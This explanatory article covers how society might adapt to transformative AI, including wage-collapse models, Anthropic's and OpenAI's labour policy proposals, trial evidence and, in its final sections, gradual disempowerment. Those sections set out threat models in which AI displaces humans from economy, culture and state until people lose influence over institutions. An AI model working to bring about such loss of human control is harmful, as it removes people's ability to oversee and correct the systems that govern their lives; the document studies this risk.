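# Influencing how society adapts to transformative AI, and why the long-run effects are hard to predict

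## What it means for society to adapt to transformative AI

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) is the adjustment of laws, institutions, customs and personal habits to what AI can do. It includes changes to unemployment insurance, school curricula, election rules and the evidence that courts accept. Much of this adjustment is unplanned and happens as people and firms get used to new tools. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think that unplanned adjustment will be too slow if AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They propose measures such as new income policies, protections for human influence over government, and sturdier institutions. Others think that such efforts will fail, or that the money and attention would do more good elsewhere. Still others doubt that anyone can know whether the long-run effects of these efforts will be good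 or bad.

### What counts as transformative

Many authors start from a definition that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy adopted. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, AI qualifies by its effect on the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A system that only read papers and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

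Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. It could perform, unaided and for about what it costs to hire people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition. The jobs and wages test is based on what AI can do rather than on what has happened, as the original definition is, so a society might meet it years before its economy looked any different.

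Some economists use the term more narrowly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. The paper also quotes Karnofsky's definition, which sets a much lower bar. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every job can still expect AI that is transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

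Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the wider definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes a three-level scale to reduce the confusion. The lowest level is AI that permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle level is AI with effects as broad as those of electricity, and the top level is AI that changes society as radically as the industrial revolution did. Change at every level is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Karnofsky's definition belongs at the top level. It suits questions about adaptation better than the narrow definition, because institutions would have to change long before machines could do every job.

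At the end of 2026, AI systems can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. More than a billion people use AI. The economic effects have been much less striking so far, and Growiec and colleagues call them disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. This is probably because firms adopt new tools slowly and then need time to reorganise work around them.

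### Changing the technology, its spread or the society around it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events along which people can act to reduce harm from AI. The stages are the development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a particular use, an initial harm and the wider impact. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes arms, the impact may come later, when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

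A developer can change the technology, for example by training the model to refuse such requests. Developers and governments can also change how it spreads. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer.

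Adaptation takes an AI capability and its spread as given, and changes society to reduce the expected harm or increase the benefit. The company in the example can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are worth less. Climate policy similarly distinguishes mitigation, which means emitting less carbon dioxide, from adaptation, which means preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

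Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because a given AI capability gets cheaper to develop over time. The computing to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Researchers have since counted 29 organisations that trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used. Supervising every developer gets harder as their number grows, and a restriction that keeps a terrorist from learning virology may also hinder a student. The argument is weaker against controls on only the few most advanced systems at any given time, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that such controls may stay workable for longer. They define resilience as a society's standing capacity to adapt, which means continuing to spot risks, choose responses and check whether they worked.

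### Broad and targeted interventions

Attempts to influence the distant future also differ in how specific their aims are. Beckstead's 2013 philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, contrasts very broad approaches, such as better education for talented young people, with very targeted ones, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Many options lie in between. Targeted interventions address one identified risk or outcome, while broad ones aim to improve society's general ability to cope with whatever problems arise. Supporters of broad interventions expect much of the benefit to come in ways they cannot list in advance. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead considered which approach does more for very long-run outcomes.

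The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two meanings of "broad". An intervention may reach its goal by many causal routes, or a route may have many steps. Promoting peace might lower the risk of a catastrophe by many long routes, while handing out bed nets saves lives by one short route. A plan with a single route can still have many steps, which makes it targeted but indirect.

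Beckstead supported broad work with a thought experiment. Someone in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and wants people in the future to have fast long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be a waste of time. Becoming a teacher, or resisting political and religious threats to science, would give later generations a better chance of working it out. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead, because most of the present risk to humanity's survival and prospects comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work can accomplish much more now. Ord adds that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times more money. AI falls between the two cases, because people can already study it, unlike the telephone in 1500, but nobody has yet seen the society it will produce.

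Adaptation can be targeted or broad. A retraining grant for insurance clerks is targeted, while a civil service that can redesign any benefit scheme in a few months is broadly useful, whether AI causes job losses or some other problem.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for society's delay in adapting to new technology. He distinguished material culture (factories, machines, goods) from adaptive culture (the laws, customs and institutions people use to adjust to material things). Material conditions usually change first, and the old rules remain for years after they no longer fit the new conditions.

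Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. These rules did little harm when people worked with hand tools. Ogburn estimated that by 1850 to 1870 machines were injuring enough people to justify automatic compensation, yet no state had a general compensation law in force before 1910. Most had one by about 1915, a delay of roughly half a century. If later accident rates held throughout, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Germany passed its compensation law in the 1880s, so machinery alone did not determine the length of the delay.

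Measuring a lag requires deciding when the old rule stopped being good enough. Ogburn inferred that date from figures on railways, coal and factory employment, so it is open to dispute. Critics attacked the concept as subjective, but according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it kept its appeal because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. Claims that institutions are "behind" AI call for the same caution, because they usually include a view about what those institutions ought to be doing.

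Ogburn thought a society might work out how to adjust to a material change before it arrived, but that this would take a great deal of foresight and planning. Many proposals for transformative AI are attempts to work out such adjustments in advance.

### An example: AI that does most office work

Suppose that AI comes to do most of the drafting, bookkeeping, scheduling, claims handling and routine analysis that people now do in offices.

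AI's effect on wages depends on whether it complements human work or can replace it. Let H be the amount of human mental work and A the amount of AI work. In the example formulas of Growiec and colleagues, human workers' income relative to income from AI is proportional to (H/A)^ω. The exponent ω is negative when the two kinds of work complement each other and positive when AI can do the work alone. Because AI work grows faster than human work, H/A shrinks towards zero, so workers' relative income rises if ω is negative and falls almost to zero if ω is positive. An office where AI does most but not all of the work contains both kinds of task.

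A falling labour share (the part of national income that goes to people for their work) does not necessarily mean lower pay, because a smaller share of a much bigger economy can still be a larger amount. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. Manual workers might gain for a while if robots take longer to build than software. But when income shifts from wages to capital, more of it goes to fewer people. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything.

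Rich countries raise much of their revenue from taxes on pay, so a fall in workers' share of national income would reduce that revenue just as more people needed support. Governments could tax profits instead, but the profits may belong to firms abroad. Growiec and colleagues observe that the effect on inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

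Schools would lose revenue, but motivating students would be a harder problem. Families accept long and expensive education partly because it leads to office jobs. If it no longer did, schools would need to give teenagers another reason to study.

Office jobs also carry social status. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a government could pay displaced workers more than they used to earn, but the money alone would not give them back a position that other people respect.

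People whose jobs are affected by AI may vote to tax it, to ban it from certain jobs, or for a candidate who blames other people for their troubles. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass job loss could cause social instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation would have been. Over a longer period, governments could also come to rely on a few AI firms for revenue and so have less need of their citizens' work and cooperation, which is one part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

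Culture also affects politics, and politics affects economic policy. A cash payment to former office workers needs a tax that voters will accept. Whether they accept it depends on how they feel about living on the payment, and that depends on whether schools and customs have given them something other than work to be proud of. An economist who studied only the payment could get the arithmetic right and still be wrong about whether it would survive the next election.

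### Three uncertainties

Any link in that story could fail, and arguments about it tend to mix up different kinds of doubt.

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and thought that only very high uncertainty was defensible. AI has advanced very quickly since, but people still disagree about how far it will go. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would count against a long acceleration. But that estimate is based on research by people, so it is weak evidence about research done by AI.

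How society will adopt AI is also uncertain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. They think each stage has a speed limit and expect the large effects to take decades. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited a forecast of AI's effects to ten years.

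Uncertainty about an intervention's effects would remain even if the other uncertainties were resolved. If everyone knew that AI would be able to do most office work by 2032 and that firms would use it at once, they still would not know whether a guaranteed income would calm politics or start a permanent quarrel over its size, let alone what either would mean a century later. Beckstead gives the framing of the United States Constitution as an example. The framers' choices clearly had the potential to shape the country for a very long time, but it would have been hard to specify beforehand which concrete measures to take.

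### The positions and what divides them

Some people would prepare policies on jobs, income and ownership before they are needed, while others worry more about keeping human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Those who distrust specific predictions tend to favour better education, public knowledge and collective decisions, or general resilience and institutional reform. Others disagree with all of these approaches. Some of them would leave adaptation to the separate choices of firms, families and local governments, and some would work on the technology first because they think well-behaved AI could then solve the remaining problems. The most visible disagreement is about speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026),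 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Both want society to prepare. People also disagree about whether anyone can forecast the social effects of AI, and about whether to act early or wait for evidence. The Collingridge dilemma makes that choice harder, because a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known. For anyone who hopes to do lasting good, it also matters whether institutional changes endure and keep their direction, and whether ignorance of their distant effects undermines the reasons for making them.

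## Preparing policies on jobs, income and ownership in advance

Governments usually design large economic rescue measures during a crisis. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to start earlier with AI, by studying its likely economic effects and building some protections before the disruption comes. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the signatories included Daron Acemoglu, who supports such preparations even though he estimates that AI will add little to output.

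Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) gives an administrative reason for preparing policies in advance. Many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and paid out billions of dollars in error. A state can replace such a system over a few years when the economy is stable, but would struggle to do so during a slump. Much of the world has less to build on, since only 52% of people worldwide are covered by any social protection scheme.

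Another reason to prepare early is political. A programmer who cannot tell whether AI will make programmers rich or redundant has a reason to support insurance against redundancy. Once people know who has gained from AI, the winners have less reason to support such insurance and more money to oppose it. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that giving everyone shares in AI companies would work as this kind of insurance.

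Clear evidence may also come too late. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled mild, middling and extreme paths for the American economy up to 2030, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. So the muted effects on employment up to 2026 are consistent with either a mild future or the start of an extreme one.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

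The main worry behind these proposals is that rising wages may not predict what comes next. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how this could happen. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. It treats work as a huge number of small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up figures takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. People can do any of the tasks, and machines can do those that require less computing than a threshold that rises every year. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

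Automation then pushes wages in two directions. The economy produces more, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But people crowd into fewer of those tasks, which reduces what each extra worker adds. Let K be the amount of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L the amount of labour and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Each automated task gets K/Φ of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) of labour. Workers earn more than machines as long as

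K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ).

As Φ rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. When the two sides meet, some people must compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns only as much as the equivalent amount of machinery. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that ratio, wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. From about 83% they fall steeply, losing roughly 85% of their value, whereas someone extrapolating from the first 80% would expect them to keep rising.

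Automation also makes investment more profitable, and new capital raises wages again, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. If they can do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

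The speed of automation matters even if some work always remains for people. With the paper's parameter values and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by 9% a year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and wages stop growing if the share shrinks by 18% a year or more. In one extension of the paper's model, land or minerals limit growth, and wages eventually fall even at the slow pace of automation in the first simulation. In another, wages can keep rising after machines could do everything, if society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

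In the model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so a wage collapse does not make it any poorer. Most real families live on wages and own little. The model therefore cannot show how much hardship would follow, because that depends on ownership and public policy, which the proposals address.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its recommendations for the United States by how bad the labour market gets. The main trigger for putting a prepared policy into effect is measured unemployment reaching a threshold. The company chose unemployment because people understand it, statisticians measure it regularly and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. It also wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and labour's share of income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

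The first tier describes an economy with about 5% unemployment, where that rate looks normal but workers' skills lose value faster than they can replace them. Anthropic mainly proposes a capital account for every American, an investment that the government starts on the owner's behalf. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborn children. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, allow withdrawals for retraining or moving house, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. This tier also includes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and grants for training that employers help to design. Firms would get tax credits for moving staff into new roles, and states would get federal money for making it easier to enter licensed occupations. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate.

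At about 10% unemployment, the level of a bad recession, the priority becomes unemployment insurance. The United States already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but the extensions can come late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency laws to supplement them. Anthropic suggests making the extensions automatic and uniform. People who had used up their benefits, and new entrants who could not find a first job, would get monthly payments for basic needs, with more for those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as care and education. The company would also support rules and incentives that make firms replace people more slowly. These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

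The third tier covers unemployment above historical peaks. Benefits would last longer and gradually move towards one common level, because it becomes hard to justify basing payments on what people earned in jobs they lost years ago. Anthropic lists capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible ways to replace lost revenue from taxes on pay, and basic income, state investment funds and worker shareholdings as ways to distribute the money. It also favours public spending on care jobs. Although ordinary policy would help least in this tier, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it, which makes this the least definite part of the framework.

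### What the unemployment rate could miss

We can use the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues to check when these triggers would fire. "Cognitive jobs" here means managerial, professional, sales and office work. The figures are for the start of 2030, and those for GDP and pay are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
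| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980. Unemployment stays below 5% throughout, so no policies beyond the first tier would take effect. In the extreme scenario, unemployment passes 10% but stays far below the 25% or so of the Great Depression. By then, owners of capital receive more than half of all income, so the tax problem that Anthropic leaves to its third tier would arrive while the second tier was in force. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still has a job when wages collapse, so the unemployment rate would not reflect the collapse at all.

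A second trigger based on wages or the labour share would cover these cases. Anthropic wants governments to monitor both, but doesn't specify the level at which either should trigger action.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the income of cognitive workers where it would have been without AI. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead, so the country could afford it. But no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, and people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly went without compensation.

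### OpenAI's proposals and the companies' interests

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, discusses similar policies more loosely. The company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund (a state investment fund that belongs to all citizens) and, as The Decoder reports, trials of a four-day week at full pay. The company also proposes shifting taxes from payrolls towards capital gains and company profits. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI wants unemployment benefits and wage insurance to rise automatically when measures of AI-driven job loss cross set thresholds, and to phase out when conditions stabilise.

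The unemployment rate rises in any recession, so Anthropic's trigger would sometimes release payments when AI had nothing to do with the job losses. OpenAI's trigger requires someone to decide which losses AI caused, and firms have reasons both to blame AI for layoffs and to deny its part in them. The cause makes little difference to a laid-off worker, which is an argument for Anthropic's simpler measure. The automatic phase-out suits a temporary shock, and Anthropic's third tier at least allows for a lasting one.

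Both companies are paying for further work. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants totalling $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. One recipient is designing "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes, even to workers who have not been dismissed. Another is linking indicators of disruption to prepared sets of policies. Results are due in 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $200 million to research and policy trials and $150 million to a fellowship programme, and says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends.

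Both companies have a financial interest in the policies they recommend. Each sells the product that might displace workers, and each would have to pay some of the taxes under discussion. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects OpenAI's paper to the company's coming sale of shares to the public and its wish to look like a responsible steward. Some of the proposals would also help the industry directly. OpenAI asks for faster development of the electricity grid (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes faster permits for data centres and power plants among its policies for almost any scenario. Accounts holding AI shares would give millions of voters a stake in the industry's profits.

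On the other side, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that taxes on AI output deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue. A bigger problem may be that few people produce the underlying research. Korinek is an author of both sets of scenarios in this section and of two other papers that Anthropic's framework cites. Korinek now works at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), but did the work on wages and AGI earlier, while at the University of Virginia. Still, because the papers share an author, they offer less independent confirmation of one another than their number suggests.

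### When a capital account pays off

Capital accounts are the clearest example of a policy whose value depends on when the disruption comes. Suppose the government puts $1,000 into an account that earns 7% a year. After 18 years, the account holds about $3,380. After three years, it holds $1,225, which is less than a month's rent in many American cities. To reach $3,380 in three years, the investment would have to earn 50% a year.

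Faster growth would not help much by itself. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the net return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% a year. At that rate, the $1,000 grows to $1,270 in three years, only $45 more than at 7%. Shares in AI companies could do far better than the average investment, which is presumably why Anthropic wants the accounts to hold them, but they could also do far worse. If investors already expect AI to be very profitable, the shares' price includes much of the gain.

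A government could deposit more, but it would need to put in about $16,300 now to give someone $20,000 in three years, compared with about $5,900 to give them the same amount in 18 years. Over three years, the account is little more than a delayed cash payment. Anthropic accepts that the accounts grow slowly and will not cushion losses that come soon, and puts them in the first tier because they have to start early to be of any use. They help most if AI transforms the economy over decades, but in that case governments would also have the most time to develop other policies.

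### What trials have found

Wage insurance has a mixed record, but one American programme had good results. It paid workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Only people aged 50 or over could claim it, so the economist Benjamin Hyman and colleagues compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Anthropic reports that the savings on unemployment benefits and the extra income tax covered the cost.

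The company also acknowledges less encouraging results from abroad. In the mid-1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project chose displaced workers by lottery and offered them 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. It increased employment only slightly. In Germany, few people used a similar scheme for workers aged 50 and over. The largest subsidy did not produce the largest effect, so the deadline, the kind of worker and whether people knew about the scheme probably all matter. Results from an American programme for workers who lost jobs to trade may not predict what would help a 30-year-old accountant.

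The effects of training programmes vary just as much. The National JTPA Study, which tested the main federal training programme of the late 1980s, randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites to the programme or a comparison group. Over 30 months, the programme raised earnings by about 10% for women and 5% for men, but not for young people who had left school. In WorkAdvance, a later trial with about 2,600 low-income adults, four providers screened applicants, trained them for particular local industries such as information technology or health care, and placed them with employers who were hiring. Earnings in the second year were about 14% higher than in the comparison group. Much of the benefit from such programmes comes from moving people into better-paid industries, which works only while those industries are hiring.

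OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to start, ran the largest recent American test of regular cash payments. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked roughly an hour less per week and did not end up in noticeably better jobs. This fits Growiec and colleagues' report that basic income trials in general have found little harm to people's willingness to work and some benefit to well-being and financial security. No country has yet adopted a basic income permanently.

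### Why the results may not carry over

None of these trials took place while machines were replacing office workers on a large scale, and the programmes were small compared with the labour market around them. A few hundred people trained by WorkAdvance can fill local vacancies, but if a government trained two million former office workers for the same kinds of job, most would find the vacancies already filled, and wages in those jobs might fall. The trial measured the gain to the people it trained, so it would have missed any loss to people who would otherwise have got those jobs.

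Changing occupation is hard even in normal times. Korinek and colleagues find that unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside cognitive work 28% of the time, and managers and professionals only 10%. They expect switching to get harder when many people search at once for jobs that other industries have not yet created. In their modest scenario, a displaced worker's search in a new occupation is about 17% as effective as it would be in the old one. They lower this to 4% in the extreme scenario, but say nobody can estimate the figure precisely because AI has not yet displaced enough people.

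The cash trials have a different weakness, which is that they tested a temporary payment to only some people. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been rash. Taxes did not rise to pay for it, and the recipients' neighbours did not get it. A permanent payment to everyone might reduce work by more, though this would do less damage if there were too few jobs anyway. The most relevant evidence probably comes from past slumps. Anthropic cites studies of the recession after 2008 and of the pandemic which found that longer unemployment benefits did little to stop people looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Lengthening benefits is therefore one of the better-supported measures for a large but temporary shock.

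Some of the same tools could do harm if the shock is permanent. Wage insurance pays only those who find another job. Retention credits reward firms for keeping people on the payroll, and can keep unproductive firms in business. These measures preserve skills and prevent needless poverty if demand for labour returns, but otherwise they direct public money to the shrinking group of people who still have work. Anthropic warns that they could strengthen the link between income and employment just when society needs to loosen it, and expects to phase some of them out if conditions approach the third tier. That may be hard because the workers and firms that receive the money will want to keep it.

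It would also be hard to tell early on whether a collapse in wages was temporary or permanent. In Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation, wages collapse and don't recover until about the ninth year, so the early years look much like those in the simulation where wages never recover. Most emergency benefits would run out long before the difference became clear. This uncertainty favours measures that do some good in either case, such as a common minimum payment that does not depend on having a job, even if it is less generous to a well-paid worker in a short recession.

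### Income or ownership

If wages stop supporting most people, a government could tax the owners of capital and share out the money, or share out the capital itself. Growiec and colleagues compare the two. In their framework, a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone without conditions, does not by itself change the gaps between people's incomes, because everybody gets the same amount. The effect on inequality comes from the tax that pays for it. The payment also has to grow with the economy. At the 15% annual growth of the extreme scenario, average income doubles in about five years, so a fixed payment would lose half its value relative to average income in that time. Owners of capital would have an incentive to lobby against raising it.

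Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from the capital stock, so payments rise automatically with the economy. Growiec and colleagues consider it the most direct remedy because it changes who owns capital as well as who receives money. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise those in need of cash would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. Anthropic's accounts do not meet this condition, because owners could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. Withdrawals would be useful in a temporary shock, but in a permanent one, someone who loses a job early in the transition might spend the whole stake on a course and have nothing left when wages fell further.

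A public wealth fund avoids the problem by keeping the shares in common ownership. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* mentions Norway's pension fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund as models. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, but they cannot sell their part of the fund. Both funds grew out of oil. Unlike oil deposits, capital can move abroad when a government tries to tax it or take a share, so most of the proposals for AI would work better if countries acted together. Growiec and colleagues discuss basing a company's contribution on its sales within the country, which it cannot move so easily.

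The paper argues that taxes on AI itself, for example on each unit of text that a model produces, could reduce inequality at first, because few people own AI companies. In the long run, however, it predicts that AI software will become abundant while the computers and robots that run it stay scarce. Income would then flow to the owners of the hardware, and a tax on software would raise less and less relative to the economy. This depends on AI services becoming cheap. A few companies with lasting control of the best models could keep prices high, and the paper deliberately leaves market structure open. A tax on AI use might therefore last longer as a source of revenue than the paper predicts.

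Consumption taxes could replace lost wage-tax revenue during the transition, since they do not depend on wages and discourage investment less than capital taxes do. They take a larger share of income from the poor unless the government designs them carefully. They would also fail if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output, because that output would never reach a human consumer. Human tax policy would no longer matter if AI took over the economy outright, so all of these comparisons assume that it does not.

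### Steering innovation towards labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask whether governments could encourage inventions that increase demand for workers, instead of relying only on redistribution to deal with a technology's effects afterwards. They judge an innovation by how far it complements labour, how well off the affected workers are and how much of the income from making the goods goes to labour. Robot taxes are one possible tool.

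They find that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly, because a worker who keeps a decent wage needs less from the state. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise at first, but beyond a certain point they fall and more redistribution becomes the better policy. Governments would then steer innovation mainly towards human well-being, and less towards making workers productive. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation similarly brings workers significant gains but reduces society's output by a growing fraction.

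The countries with the weakest safety nets have the most to gain from steering, but most are poorly placed to do it because they buy AI from companies elsewhere. Even a country with large AI companies would struggle to decide which products to encourage, because a product that at first makes an employee more valuable can replace that employee within a year or two, without any change in the law or in what the company calls it. Anthropic observed in 2025 that users of its Claude models were handing over whole tasks more often and working alongside the model less.

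## Keeping human influence over the economy, culture and the state

A basic income or a public wealth fund protects people only as long as a government is willing to pay it out. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this willingness depends partly on governments needing their citizens, and that AI could remove that need. In what the paper calls gradual disempowerment, people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI took over their roles, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

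### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people's interests reasonably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, in which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the paper, accepts that wars and pollution are exceptions but points out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

Institutions serve people's interests partly because of deliberate controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a religion needs believers who teach it to their children. These needs limit neglect even in a dictatorship, since a ruler who lets the population starve will soon run out of soldiers.

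AI can remove these needs one at a time. An organisation that uses cheaper and better machines pulls ahead of its competitors, which must copy it or shrink. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI beats human traders, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. These early users gain power, so nobody sees a reason to stop. Later, a company's share price collapses after its board overrules an AI that had the better strategy, and government officials find they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

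The deliberate controls then weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, and voters have less leverage if they cannot strike. Institutions also pursue their targets, such as profit or audience size, with much more powerful tools, so any gap between the target and what people want does more damage. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

Irreversibility matters to the argument because people often hand over decisions without harm, as when a patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. By this definition, a parliament could still vote on every law and be powerless if its votes no longer changed what happened.

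### How it could happen in each system

People influence the economy as workers and as consumers. Workers can refuse some jobs, report crimes and go on strike. Firms produce food, houses and holidays because workers spend their wages on them. If AI did the work, firms would produce for whoever still had money. If the owners of data centres and factories outbid other people for land and energy, those people would become poorer in absolute terms, not just relative to the owners. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes an extreme case in which businesses that sell to the public shrink for lack of customers, while the owners of land, energy, computers and robots trade with one another.

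According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, people will probably compete at first with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than directly with independent machines. Such a team could win business because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well than a purely human team's would. People could therefore lose influence even while employment stayed high.

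Culture has depended on people to create it, pass it on and decide what to keep. This limited how harmful an idea could become, because ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members. AI could keep producing and spreading an idea whatever happened to the people who believed it. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, disagrees with much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point here. He writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint disappears when AI can do the work.

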